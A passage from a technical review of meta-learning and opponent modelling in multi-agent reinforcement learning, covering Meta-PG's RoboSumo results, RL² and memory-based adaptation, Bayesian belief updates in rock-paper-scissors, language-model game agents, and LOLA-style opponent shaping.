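The researchers repeated each match 100 times. The table shows the agents' win rates over the last 25 rounds, in percent, with the margins of the 95% confidence intervals. All the agents used an LSTM, a network with a memory that it updates at every time step. Only RL² kept this memory from one episode to the next.

| Agent | Opponent | Meta-PG | Tracking | RL² |
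|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Ant | 44.0 ± 7.7 | 30.0 ± 6.7 | 24.9 ± 5.4 |
| Ant | Bug | 34.6 ± 8.1 | 15.6 ± 7.1 | 21.0 ± 6.3 |
| Ant | Spider | 35.1 ± 7.7 | 27.6 ± 8.4 | 24.8 ± 10.5 |
| Bug | Ant | 39.5 ± 7.1 | 26.6 ± 7.4 | 33.5 ± 6.9 |
| Bug | Bug | 43.7 ± 8.0 | 21.2 ± 4.2 | 28.6 ± 7.4 |
| Bug | Spider | 52.0 ± 13.9 | 42.6 ± 12.9 | 45.8 ± 8.1 |
| Spider | Ant | 45.3 ± 10.9 | 48.0 ± 9.8 | 40.3 ± 9.7 |
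| Spider | Bug | 48.4 ± 9.2 | 43.9 ± 7.1 | 38.4 ± 7.2 |
| Spider | Spider | 46.7 ± 3.8 | 42.2 ± 3.9 | 33.9 ± 7.2 |

Meta-PG had the highest mean win rate in eight of the nine pairings, and tracking did slightly better in the other, the Spider against the Ant. Averaged over all nine, Meta-PG won 43%, tracking 33% and RL² 32%.

These averages combine very different results for different bodies. Meta-PG leads tracking by about 13 points for the Ant and 15 for the Bug, but only 2 for the Spider. In every pairing, its confidence interval overlaps with that of the better alternative. A difference can be real even when intervals overlap, so it is better to compare each lead with the combined error of the two means. If the errors are independent, the lead is larger than the combined error in three pairings: Ant against Ant, Ant against Bug, and Bug against Bug. Chance could explain Meta-PG's other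 five leads. The intervals come from repeated matches, so they do not measure how much the results would vary if the researchers trained the agents again.

Only the Bug's mean win rate against the Spider exceeds 50%. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues claimed that a meta-learning agent can quickly learn to defeat a stronger agent that does not use meta-learning. According to the table, the meta-learners more often kept up with an improving opponent than defeated it. But some of the episodes they did not win may have been draws, so a win rate of 44% does not mean that the opponent won 56%.

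### How the matches developed

The meta-learners again started badly and improved. On their project page, Al-Shedivat and colleagues report that the Ant's win rate with Meta-PG rose from 25–35% to 40–48%. With other methods, it fell from 40–45% to 15–20% as the opponents improved. The Bug's win rate rose from below 40% to 48–54% with Meta-PG and fell from 45–55% to below 40% with the others. The final figures for Meta-PG are somewhat higher than the averages in the table, which cover the whole last quarter of each match.

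The wrestlers' tactics changed too. The Ant switched to swift attacks against the Bug, which it outweighs by 30%. It learned to unbalance the Spider, which is three times as heavy as the Ant, and slowly push it out. The Bug often went underneath the Ant.

Most of the improvement took about 100 episodes, a third of the match, so the agent needed many episodes in total even though it had few between the opponent's changes. Every update restarts from θ, so the agent cannot gradually build a better policy in its parameters the way tracking does. The improvement probably came from the buffer of stored games. The buffer takes 25 rounds to fill, so the early updates had far less data than the later ones.

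The comparison with RL² was less fair than the one with tracking. During training, the program cleared the RL² network's memory whenever the opponent's version changed, so the network could not learn how one version leads to the next. Meta-PG, however, trained on pairs of consecutive versions. The gradients that trained the recurrent networks also reached back only 10 time steps, in episodes of up to 500, which makes it hard for a network to learn to remember something from an earlier episode. The low scores of RL² are therefore weak evidence against adapting through memory.

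### More episodes per round

Al-Shedivat and colleagues next varied the number of episodes per round from 3 to 90, repeating each match 20 times. Meta-PG's win rate hardly changed. Tracking improved with more data, and with more than about 50 episodes per round it also learned to compete with the opponents. At 90 episodes, the agent has as much data per round as the opponent needed to train from one version to the next, so ordinary learning is no longer at a disadvantage.

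The design of the update explains why Meta-PG gained so little. Meta-PG always takes three gradient steps from the same starting point, with step sizes fixed in training. More episodes make the direction of these steps more accurate but do not let the policy move further from θ, whereas tracking has no such limit. The researchers suggested making the update more flexible as more data becomes available, but left this for later work. An agent that does not know how quickly its opponents will change would need some way to move from the trained update to ordinary learning.

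### Rating 105 agents

In the tests described so far, the opponents followed a recorded sequence of versions. To compare the methods directly, the researchers had 105 agents play each other. The agents covered three body types, seven combinations of network and adaptation method, and five stages of training, from 500 to 2,000 iterations. The researchers drew 1,000 random pairs, and each pair played a match of 100 rounds with three episodes per round. Each agent could adapt during a match and returned to its original state before the next.

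The researchers rated the agents with TrueSkill, a system similar to the Elo ratings in chess. It describes the skill of an agent by a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, and updates both after every match. The probability that agent a beats agent b is

P = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(2β² + σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β, here 4.17, determines how much luck affects a match. The published score is μ − 3σ, so an agent gets a high score only if the system is fairly certain of its skill.

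The best agent, a Bug with an LSTM and Meta-PG, scored 31.7, and an Ant with the same method came second with 30.8. The best agent with tracking, also a Bug, scored 29.1. The best with RL² scored 28.6, and the best LSTM without adaptation scored 28.4. According to the formula, the top agent would beat the best tracking agent 69% of the time. This advantage is clear but not overwhelming, and it is based on few matches, since 1,000 matches among 105 agents give each agent about 19.

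Memory within an episode mattered more than the method of adaptation. The best meta-learner whose simpler network had no memory scored 23.4, five points below the LSTM agent that did not adapt, and would win 23% of matches against it. Within each network type, however, the meta-learners ranked first.

### Are meta-learners the fittest?

The last experiment imitated natural selection. Al-Shedivat and colleagues made ten copies of each agent, for a population of 1,050. In each of ten generations, 1,000 random pairs played a match, and the program then removed the losers and duplicated the winners. The paper suggests that "meta-learners are the fittest" because they came to dominate the population.

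However, repeated selection can turn a small advantage into a large majority. Suppose half of a population is type A and half is type B, and A wins 60% of the matches between them. If every agent plays one match per generation and a copy of the winner replaces the loser, A's share rises from 50% to 55% after the first generation and to 89% after the tenth. Agents in the experiment played nearly two matches per generation on average, which speeds up the process. The takeover therefore shows which method had an advantage in this population, but the ratings better indicate how large it was.

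Body type also influenced which agents survived. According to the project page, the Spiders died out, the number of Bugs more than doubled, and the number of Ants stayed the same. Even the Spiders that used Meta-PG died out, although the researchers had balanced the bodies by mass. The Spiders may have died out because an eight-legged body is harder to control. *Recursive Reasoning Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested a different learning method on the same three bodies. That method had a smaller advantage on the Spider, probably because learning the basic movements was difficult with limited data.

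The rules of the contest favoured Meta-PG too. With three episodes per round, tracking had too little data to learn much, and the test with longer rounds suggests that the ranking could change with 60 episodes per round. The selection also ignored training time, which was about ten times longer for the meta-learners. "Fittest" is a fair description of the meta-learners in matches with few episodes between changes, frequent rewards, and opponents similar to those in the training pool, but the experiments give little reason to expect the same result under other conditions.

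### Opponents that did not react, and opponents that changed too fast

The opponents in the main test had finished their self-play training before the match began. They changed from round to round, but the agent's actions could not influence those changes. Every method therefore faced the same sequence of opponents, which made the comparison consistent. Kim and colleagues call this setup contrived. An opponent that learned during the match might, for example, look for the agent's weaknesses, whereas these opponents had learned only by playing against themselves.

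The matches between the 105 agents did not have this limitation, as both sides could respond to each other. Meta-PG came first there as well, which counts in its favour because it had trained only against recorded opponents. But some of the agents did not adapt at all, and those that used tracking probably changed little with only three episodes per round. The ratings therefore do not show how well Meta-PG copes with opponents that quickly learn to counter it.

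Fast-changing opponents also caused problems during training. In the test mentioned earlier, both wrestlers were Ants with memoryless networks, one learning by self-play and the other by Meta-PG, and the researchers repeated the training 15 times at each opponent speed. Training succeeded only if the opponent took at most four learning steps per iteration. With faster opponents, the outer loop failed to find a useful update, so training an agent on faster opponents is not a simple way to prepare it for them.

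The four-step limit applies to one body and one type of network, and may differ for an LSTM. OpenAI's website summary also restricts the method to environments that do not diverge "too wildly" from previous ones. None of the experiments had an opponent that switched abruptly between strategies or was replaced by another opponent mid-match.

### Attempts to repeat the results

In 2021, Kim and colleagues tried to use RoboSumo for their own method, Meta-MAPG, which extends Meta-PG to opponents that the agent can influence. They found that training was very sensitive to the relative weights of the different rewards, and they could not reproduce the 2017 results with the default weights. This sensitivity is a particular concern for Meta-PG because the rewards affect both training and adaptation during a match. The main evidence for the method in a competitive physical task therefore comes from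 a single group. However, one failed attempt does not refute the original results, especially as Kim and colleagues used a modified version of Meta-PG.

The same researchers then tested Meta-PG on a cooperative task. Two agents jointly control a simulated cheetah, with one moving the front leg and the other the back leg. The second agent has already learned to run left and must now learn to run right with its new partner. On average over ten training runs, partners trained with Meta-PG earned more reward than partners that used an ordinary policy gradient. However, each update used 64 episodes and the match included only a few updates, so the test provides little evidence about adaptation from three episodes. The agents also shared a goal, so the learning partner was not trying to defeat the meta-learner.

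No independent replication of the RoboSumo comparison seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. OpenAI released the environments and the trained policies, which other researchers have used for different purposes. *Learning Policy Representations in Multiagent Systems* (2018) used matches among 25 RoboSumo agents to learn compact descriptions of their policies. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) started from imitations of the released Ants and found a better way to choose opponents in self-play than drawing past versions at random. *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* (2023) used sumo ants as a benchmark, and *CompetEvo* (2024) let the wrestlers' bodies evolve along with their policies.

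Later projects often changed the rewards, which makes their results hard to compare with those of 2017. Kim and others also used RoboSumo in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but they gave 5 points for a win instead of 2,000 and used different additional rewards. *HARL-A* (2025) has its own sumo arena, in which robots first learn to walk, then to push a block out of the ring, and then to wrestle. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the ants can observe their opponent's speed and joint positions, which the 2017 wrestlers could not. This would make it easier for an adaptive agent to recognise a change in the opponent's tactics, so a test of Meta-PG in that arena would not be a strict replication.

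## Adapting through memory instead of gradient steps

Meta-PG adapts by changing the policy's parameters between rounds. A network with memory can adapt while its parameters stay fixed, because its actions depend on both what it has stored and what it currently observes. This is called in-context adaptation. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman et al., 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2016), both published in November 2016, describe nearly the same way of training such a network to do this.

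### What the memory holds

RL² uses a recurrent network, which computes a new memory state at every time step from the old one and the latest input. The memory state is a list of numbers, 48 of them in most of Wang and colleagues' experiments. In symbols,

h_t = f_θ(h_{t−1}, s_t, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, d_{t−1})

where s_t is the current state of the game, a_{t−1} the agent's last action, r_{t−1} the reward for it, and d_{t−1} a flag that equals 1 if an episode has just ended. The network then chooses its next action on the basis of h_t.

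Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the reward only to train the network, but here the reward is also an input. When Wang and colleagues removed this input, the network did no better than chance on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options ("arms") with unknown payoffs. It could not tell which arm had produced a reward. In most games, the opponent's visible moves also provide information.

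Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes with the same task. The memory carries over from one episode to the next, and the program clears it when the trial ends. If each task is an opponent, a trial is all the games against that opponent.

The outer loop trains θ with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to maximise the expected discounted reward over the whole trial. The same parameters determine both how the memory changes and how the agent acts on it. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, explains that the parameters change only once every K episodes, while the memory state adapts throughout. The inner loop contains no gradient step, so the outer loop does not need the second derivatives that make Meta-PG slow to train.

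Because the objective covers the whole trial, an early action gets credit for everything it makes possible later, whereas Meta-PG gives credit only for the next round. Wang and colleagues tested this with an eleven-armed bandit and five choices per episode. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount showed which arm gave 5. The network learned to choose the eleventh arm first and then the best arm four times, which gives a total reward of 20.55 on average. An agent that ignored the clue and tried new arms until it found the best one would average 11.

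### Training a network to forget

In RL², the task stays the same throughout a trial, so the network never learns that old evidence can go out of date. Wang and colleagues also trained a network on bandits that change within an episode. One arm gave a reward with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and p jumped often in some episodes and rarely in others. The network had to infer the kind of episode from its own rewards alone.

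The network lost less reward than two standard bandit algorithms, and less than a simple rule that corrects its estimate by a fixed fraction of each error. When the researchers fitted this rule to the network's choices, the fraction was higher in episodes with frequent jumps. The network had learned to discount old rewards more quickly when the environment changed more quickly. The competing algorithms were not designed for episodes that change at different speeds, which made them easier to beat.

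A network probably can't learn to forget an opponent's old strategy unless the training opponents switch while its memory is running. The RL² agents in RoboSumo lost their memory at every switch, so they had no practice at forgetting old strategies.

### Keeping a belief about the opponent

A designer can have the agent keep an explicit belief, which is a probability for each type of opponent it might be facing, instead of letting training determine what the memory contains. Suppose there are two types of opponent in rock-paper-scissors, and both play paper with probability 0.2. The first plays rock with probability 0.6 and scissors with probability 0.2, and the second plays with those two probabilities swapped. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each type.

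Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by the probability that this type would make the observed move, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the opponent plays rock, the probability of the rock-heavy type becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

and after a second rock it is

(0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.9

The agent then chooses the move with the highest expected payoff. Let b be the probability that the opponent is the rock-heavy type. Paper earns 0.4 a round against that type and loses 0.4 against the other, so its expected payoff is 0.8b − 0.4. Rock earns nothing against the first type and 0.4 against the second, so its expected payoff is 0.4(1 − b). Paper is therefore better when b exceeds 2/3, and at b = 0.9 it earns an average of 0.32 a round.

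A trained memory can work like such a belief. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), a meta-trained recurrent network approximates the policy that makes the best use of a Bayesian belief, provided that the network is expressive enough and training finds the best parameters. Training can fail to find them. On a bandit with 50 arms and 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9 on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, a method based on Bayesian calculation. When Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, it performed as well as the index. The network was evidently expressive enough, but reinforcement learning had not found the right parameters.

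### When the opponent switches

In the rock-paper-scissors example, each rock triples the odds that the opponent is the rock-heavy type, and each scissors divides them by three. After two rocks, the odds are 9 to 1. If the opponent then switches to the scissors-heavy strategy, the agent keeps playing paper until the odds are even again. This takes five rounds on average, and the agent loses 2 points.

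The delay grows with the agent's confidence. After 20 rounds against the rock-heavy strategy, rocks typically outnumber scissors by eight, and the odds are 6,561 to 1 in favor of that strategy. If the opponent switches at this point, the odds take another 20 rounds on average to return to even, and the agent loses an average of 8 points in that time. If the opponent switches after 200 rounds, this takes about 200 more. The agent's arithmetic is correct under the assumption that the opponent never switches, which no longer holds.

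One remedy is to include switches in the model. If the agent assumes a 5% chance that the opponent changes type between rounds, it replaces its belief b with 0.95b + 0.05(1 − b) before each round. Then b never exceeds 0.95 at the start of a round, so two scissors in a row make the agent abandon paper however long the match has lasted. But a rock-heavy opponent that has not switched still has a 4% chance of playing scissors in any two given consecutive rounds, and when it does, the agent gives up a profitable reply unnecessarily.

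The agent can also forget at a fixed rate. If it reduces the weight of all earlier evidence by 10% each round, its typical odds when playing a rock-heavy opponent level off at 81 to 1. Within six rounds of a switch, the average evidence falls below the threshold for playing paper. Faster forgetting would shorten the delay but make the agent more likely to mistake a run of chance moves for a change of strategy.

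A third option is to keep the full belief and reset it when the recent moves become too improbable. For example, the agent could return to even odds whenever at least four of the last five moves were scissors. A rock-heavy opponent produces such a sequence in 0.7% of five-round stretches and a scissors-heavy one in 34%, so false alarms are rare but detection often takes more than five rounds. The agent needs only a model of the old strategy to notice that an opponent has abandoned it, so a detector can also help when the new strategy is unfamiliar.

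### From lists of types to embeddings and transformers

Real opponents rarely come from a short list. Many methods therefore replace the list with an embedding, a vector that a network computes from the opponent's past play. Opponents that behave alike get similar vectors, and the policy receives the vector as an extra input. A new opponent's vector can then fall between those of familiar opponents instead of matching one of them.

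Other methods generate the candidates themselves. *Model-Based Opponent Modeling* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of the environment to simulate how the opponent might improve its policy and how it might respond to the agent's own reasoning. It then mixes these imagined policies according to their similarity to the opponent's actual behaviour. The candidates therefore include strategies the opponent has not yet used, which is an advantage against an opponent that is still learning. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (Huang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) instead infers the other agents' goals, updates these beliefs within and between episodes, and uses them for planning. Such beliefs may remain useful when an opponent changes its moves but keeps the same goal.

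Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can take the record of earlier play as input, known as the context, instead of compressing it into a fixed list of numbers. *Towards Offline Opponent Modeling with In-context Learning* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces a transformer called TAO that learns from recorded games and then adapts to unknown opponents through its context. The paper reports fast adaptation in competitive games with both sparse and frequent rewards, including against opponents that were not in the training data. However, the opponents' policies are fixed, so TAO only has to recognise a strategy, which is easier than keeping up with one that changes.

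Jing and colleagues conclude from their theoretical analysis that TAO is equivalent to Bayesian posterior sampling. An agent using this method draws one opponent type at random according to its belief and plays the best response to that type. In the example above, with b = 0.9, it would play paper 90% of the time and rock 10%, and earn 0.29 a round instead of 0.32. The variety doesn't help in rock-paper-scissors, because the agent sees the opponent's move whatever it plays, but it may be worth the lower payoff in a game where the agent has to try different actions to learn about its opponent.

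*Opponent Modeling with In-Context Search* (Jing et al., 2024), from the same group, introduces OMIS, which trains a transformer with three parts. According to the abstract, an actor chooses responses to the opponent, an imitator predicts the opponent's actions, and a critic estimates the value of positions. Before each move, the agent can use them to search possible continuations. The researchers prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that OMIS without search comes to recognise the opponent's policy and that search improves on the actor's choices. In their experiments, OMIS adapted more effectively and consistently than other methods in competitive, cooperative and mixed games. The search requires the agent to be able to simulate the game.

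*In-Context Exploiter for Extensive-Form Games* (2024) uses a program to generate a varied set of opponents and ordinary reinforcement learning to find a good reply to each. A transformer then trains on the record of those games and learns to play any position at the table against an unknown opponent. This avoids much of the difficulty that Duan and colleagues had with RL², because the transformer does not have to discover good play and learn to recognise opponents at the same time. The variety of the generated opponents still limits which opponents the transformer can recognise.

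### Language models that adapt during play

A language model can adapt to an opponent without special training if its prompt contains the record of earlier rounds. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Against 240 classical strategies, the models did at least as well as the best of them. In a second experiment, the opponent's strategy changed abruptly mid-game. The models detected the change within a few rounds but adapted more slowly than human players.

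For repeated negotiations, *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) proposes using a second language model to simulate the opponent. This model reads the record of past negotiations and predicts the opponent's responses, so the agent can evaluate a move before making it. The paper rejects repeated fine-tuning because it requires too much data and computation during play. When the simulator is uncertain, its predictions lean towards outcomes that favour the agent.

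The simulated opponent reflects the average of the real opponent's past behaviour. The paper includes a proof that this does not prevent the agent from adapting to an opponent that changes over time. The average can still lag well behind an abrupt switch. If a rock-heavy opponent becomes scissors-heavy after 20 rounds, the best reply to its average play changes only about 10 rounds later. If the switch comes after 200 rounds, the delay is about 100 rounds.

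Meta-training can teach a language model to make better use of the record. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, a method for tasks without opponents. It improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by 11% in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14% in Minesweeper and 19% in a simulated web shop.

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, extended the approach to games against opponents, using Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. The model plays three games against the same opponent. After each game, it writes a reflection on its mistakes and a plan for the next one, and the prompt for later games includes these reflections. The reward for game n is the improvement over the previous game:

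R̃_n = R_n − R_{n−1}, with R_0 = 0

The three rewards add up to R₃, the result of the last game. A win is worth 10 points, a draw 0 and a loss −10, so a loss followed by a draw and a win gives −10 + 10 + 10 = 10, the same total as three wins. Early losses therefore don't lower the total, although a discount between games gives the first game some weight in training. This objective suits a player who can practise before the game that matters, but it encourages the wrong behaviour in a match where every game counts.

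The training opponents for noughts and crosses were a search program, players with a preferred pattern, and random players. For Kuhn poker, a three-card game, they were conservative, aggressive and intermediate players. The opponent's identity was hidden from the model, and the opponent kept the same strategy for all three games. The table gives the reported success rates in percent.

| Method | Noughts and crosses | Kuhn poker |
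|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no reflections | 3.9 | 64.8 |
| Written reflections, no training | 24.2 | 64.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 41.4 | 65.6 |
| LaMer | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| MAGE | 67.2 | 65.6 |

The scores are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each method played 128 test matches. If so, MAGE's lead over ordinary reinforcement learning in noughts and crosses is far larger than chance would explain, but its 7-point lead over LaMer is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 6 points. In Kuhn poker, MAGE would have won just one more match than the untrained model. Yang and colleagues consider 65.6% the theoretical maximum in that game, so adaptation could barely raise the score.

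They define success as winning at least one of the first k games, but label the main results as performance in the final game. Under the first definition, a player that wins 30% of its games and learns nothing would score 66% after three games. The comparison between methods would still be informative, but some of the rise from one game to the next could come from the extra attempts rather than learning.

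MAGE also faced a stronger search program than the one it had trained against, simulating 1,000 games per move instead of 100. MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2% to 100% by the final game. A draw is a good result against a program that is almost impossible to beat, but this program resembled one from training. Success against the weaker search program fell from 67.2% to 57.8% when patterned and random players made up a larger share of the training pool. It fell to 54.7% when the training algorithm compared results across different opponents, probably because a win over a random player then counted as much as a win over a strong one.

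*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) tested language models in a game between a seeker and a hider, with six classes of opponent. Against the most sophisticated opponent, which models how another agent learns, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 (2024) scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider. The 72-billion-parameter version did worse, scoring −13.0 and −16.1. More reasoning effort did not consistently improve play either. Training improved play against the familiar opponent, but the benefit did not carry over evenly to others. Against GPT-5.4, a model trained to output only its actions scored +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider.

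### Memory compared with gradient steps

Memory adapts faster than Meta-PG because it can change the agent's behaviour at the next time step, mid-game, while Meta-PG adapts only after a round ends. Memory can also use evidence that involves no reward, such as an opponent's opening move, which makes it the more natural choice when the only reward is the final result. Earlier results were mixed. Agents with memory did better in the mazes of Stadie and colleagues, but Meta-PG did better in RoboSumo, where RL² trained at a disadvantage.

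The advantage can disappear when more data is available. Duan and colleagues tested RL² on randomly generated tasks with ten states, five actions and ten steps per episode, and compared its total reward with that of several hand-designed algorithms.

| Episodes per task | RL² | Best other algorithm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 | +4% |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 | +4% |
| 50 | 936.1 | 930.7 | +1% |
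| 75 | 1,428.8 | 1,449.2 | −1% |
| 100 | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 | −3% |

RL² did well with few episodes, probably because it had learned to stop exploring early. With many episodes, the outer loop has to learn from much longer trials, which Duan and colleagues believe is harder. Meta-PG also gains little from more data, so tracking may be better for a long match against an opponent that changes slowly.

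Unfamiliar opponents are a problem for both approaches, but adapting through memory depends more on what the agent met in training. Wang and colleagues trained networks on bandits where one arm's probability of reward determined the other's. These networks did well on new bandits with the same relationship, even with a wider range of probabilities. On bandits with unrelated arms, they did worse than a network trained on such bandits, because they still relied on the relationship they had learned.

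An explicit belief can fail in the same way. Suppose the agent that knows only the rock-heavy and scissors-heavy types meets an opponent that plays paper 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. The best reply is scissors, which earns 0.4 a round. But scissors is not the best reply to either known type or to any mixture of the two, so the agent will never play it, however many rounds it observes. A policy-gradient learner that sometimes plays scissors would eventually discover that scissors wins. *L2E* (2021) aims to speed up this kind of learning by training a base policy that adapts to completely new opponents after a few interactions. The gradient learner can therefore recover from a wrong assumption, but recovery may take a long time because a few games still give only a noisy gradient.

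An opponent that knows how the agent updates its belief can also exploit those updates. At even odds, the agent plays rock because it has the highest expected payoff. If the opponent also plays rock, the round is a draw, and the agent raises its probability for the rock-heavy type to 0.75 and switches to paper. The opponent then plays scissors, which wins the round and returns the odds to even. By alternating rock and scissors, the opponent wins every second round and never loses. An agent that ignored the evidence and mixed its moves equally would have broken even on average.

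## Influencing how the opponent learns

The opponent that alternates rock and scissors wins because it knows how the agent's belief responds to each move. An agent can use the same kind of knowledge against an opponent that learns. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its own behaviour to steer the opponent's learning in a direction it prefers. Meta-PG cannot do this because it treats the sequence of opponents as given. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method for opponent shaping, known as LOLA, a month before Meta-PG appeared. Al-Shedivat worked on both methods.

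### Looking one learning step ahead

Let φ_i be the parameters of the agent's policy, φ_j those of the opponent's, and V_i and V_j their expected returns. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own return and treats the other player's parameters as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it will get after the opponent's next learning step:

V_i(φ_i, φ_j + Δφ_j), where Δφ_j = η ∇_j V_j(φ_i, φ_j)

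The subscript of ∇ indicates whose parameters vary, and η is the opponent's step size. The formula for Δφ_j assumes that the opponent is a naive learner. If its step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V_i(φ_i, φ_j + Δφ_j) ≈ V_i(φ_i, φ_j) + Δφ_j · ∇_j V_i

The last term is the agent's gain or loss from the opponent's learning step. Foerster and colleagues differentiate this expression with respect to φ_i. In the last term, they count only the effect of φ_i on the step Δφ_j and ignore its effect on ∇_j V_i. The update becomes

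φ_i ← φ_i + δ ∇_i V_i + δη (∇_j V_i)ᵀ ∇_i∇_j V_j

where δ is the agent's own step size. Without the last term, this is the naive learner's update. The extra term has two factors. The gradient ∇_j V_i measures how the agent's return changes with the opponent's parameters, and the mixed second derivative ∇_i∇_j V_j measures how the agent's parameters alter the opponent's next step. The product pushes the agent towards policies that make the opponent, in pursuing its own return, raise the agent's return as well.

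Earlier researchers had also predicted the opponent's next learning step, but their agents only looked for a good reply to it. A LOLA agent takes into account that its own policy affects that step.

### Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

The main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get −1 each per round, and two who defect get −2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator −3. A player therefore always earns 1 point more in the current round by defecting, but gets 2 points more when the other player cooperates than when the other defects.

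Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after the opponent cooperates and with probability q after the opponent defects. By defecting, the opponent gains 1 point now but loses 2(p − q) points on average in the next round. With the discount factor of 0.96 that Foerster and colleagues used, the opponent does better by cooperating once p − q exceeds about 0.52. A naive learner ignores how its own p and q affect what its opponent learns. If two naive learners start with p close to q, each does better by defecting, so both learn to defect. LOLA's extra term pushes p up and q down, because this turns the opponent's gradient towards cooperation. At p = 1 and q = 0, with cooperation in the first round, the policy is tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move.

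In the experiments, each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Having so few parameters let the program calculate returns and derivatives exactly. From 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues reported a probability of tit-for-tat of 81.0% for pairs of LOLA agents and 20.8% for pairs of naive learners. LOLA agents received an average reward of −1.06 per round, and naive learners −1.98. The 20.8% cannot be the share of naive pairs that learned to cooperate, because their average reward would then have been about −1.8. When the agents had to estimate derivatives from sampled games, LOLA's probability of tit-for-tat fell to 66.4% and its average reward to −1.17.

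Different types of learner also played each other. The table shows the reward per round of the agent named on the left.

| Agent | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |

Agents did better with LOLA than with naive learning against all three opponents. When a LOLA agent met a naive learner, it scored −1.28 and the naive learner scored −1.54, though the naive learner still did better than it would have against another naive learner. Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent uses LOLA, but it scored −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that a second LOLA agent would have scored. Foerster and colleagues warned that an adversary could still find weaknesses in LOLA by searching more widely than gradient methods do.

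LOLA also had the highest average reward in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against four older learning algorithms. In matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which one player wants the two coins to match and the other wants them to differ, it finished near the middle. But two LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium, playing heads half the time, while naive learners kept moving from one nearly deterministic policy to another.

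The Coin Game was a harder test, in which two agents, each with its own colour, move on a grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin is its colour. If both agents take every coin they can, they average 0. Naive learners did this, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

LOLA adapts slowly. The agents that learned from sampled games used 4,000 games per update, so a match with three games per round would give them far too little data. The method also starts from an arbitrary policy, with no prior training to prepare it for shaping a new opponent.

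### Adding the opponent's learning to Meta-PG

Kim and colleagues combined LOLA's idea with meta-learning in Meta-MAPG, which trains the agent's starting policy for a series of learning steps by both players. They play K episodes, update their policies by policy gradient, and repeat. The outer loop optimises the starting parameters φ_i⁰ to maximise the agent's total return after the updates.

For a single update, the gradient with respect to φ_i⁰ is

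expected value of G_i(τ₁) · [ ∇ log π(τ₀|φ_i⁰) + ∇ log π(τ₁|φ_i¹) + ∇ log π(τ₁|φ_j¹) ]

Here τ₀ stands for the games before the update and τ₁ for those after it, φ_i¹ and φ_j¹ are the agent's and opponent's updated parameters, and G_i is the agent's return. The first two terms in the brackets, which also appear in Meta-PG, account for the data the starting policy collects and for its effect on the agent's own update. The new term accounts for the starting policy's effect on the opponent's update. The opponent learned from games in which the agent played φ_i⁰, so φ_j¹ depends on φ_i⁰. If the opponent's learning did not depend on the agent's play, as with the recorded wrestlers in RoboSumo, this term would be zero and Meta-MAPG would reduce to Meta-PG.

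With several updates, the gradient contains such terms for each one. Each update starts from the latest policy rather than the initial parameters, so Meta-MAPG does not need the importance weights that Meta-PG uses during play. The outer loop can also credit an early action for its consequences several rounds later.

### An example with two numbers

Kim and colleagues illustrate the missing term with a zero-sum game in which each policy is a single number. The agent's value is φ_i φ_j and the opponent's is −φ_i φ_j. Suppose both use a step size of 0.5 and the opponent starts at φ_j = 1. If the agent starts at φ_i, one learning step takes the players to

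φ_i + 0.5 and 1 − 0.5φ_i

The agent's value after the update is the product of the two new positions, 0.5 + 0.75φ_i − 0.5φ_i². Its true gradient is 0.75 − φ_i. Meta-PG treats the opponent's new position as constant, so its gradient equals that position, 1 − 0.5φ_i.

| Agent's start | Agent after update | Opponent after update | Agent's value | Meta-PG's gradient | True gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
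| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.78 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.25 |

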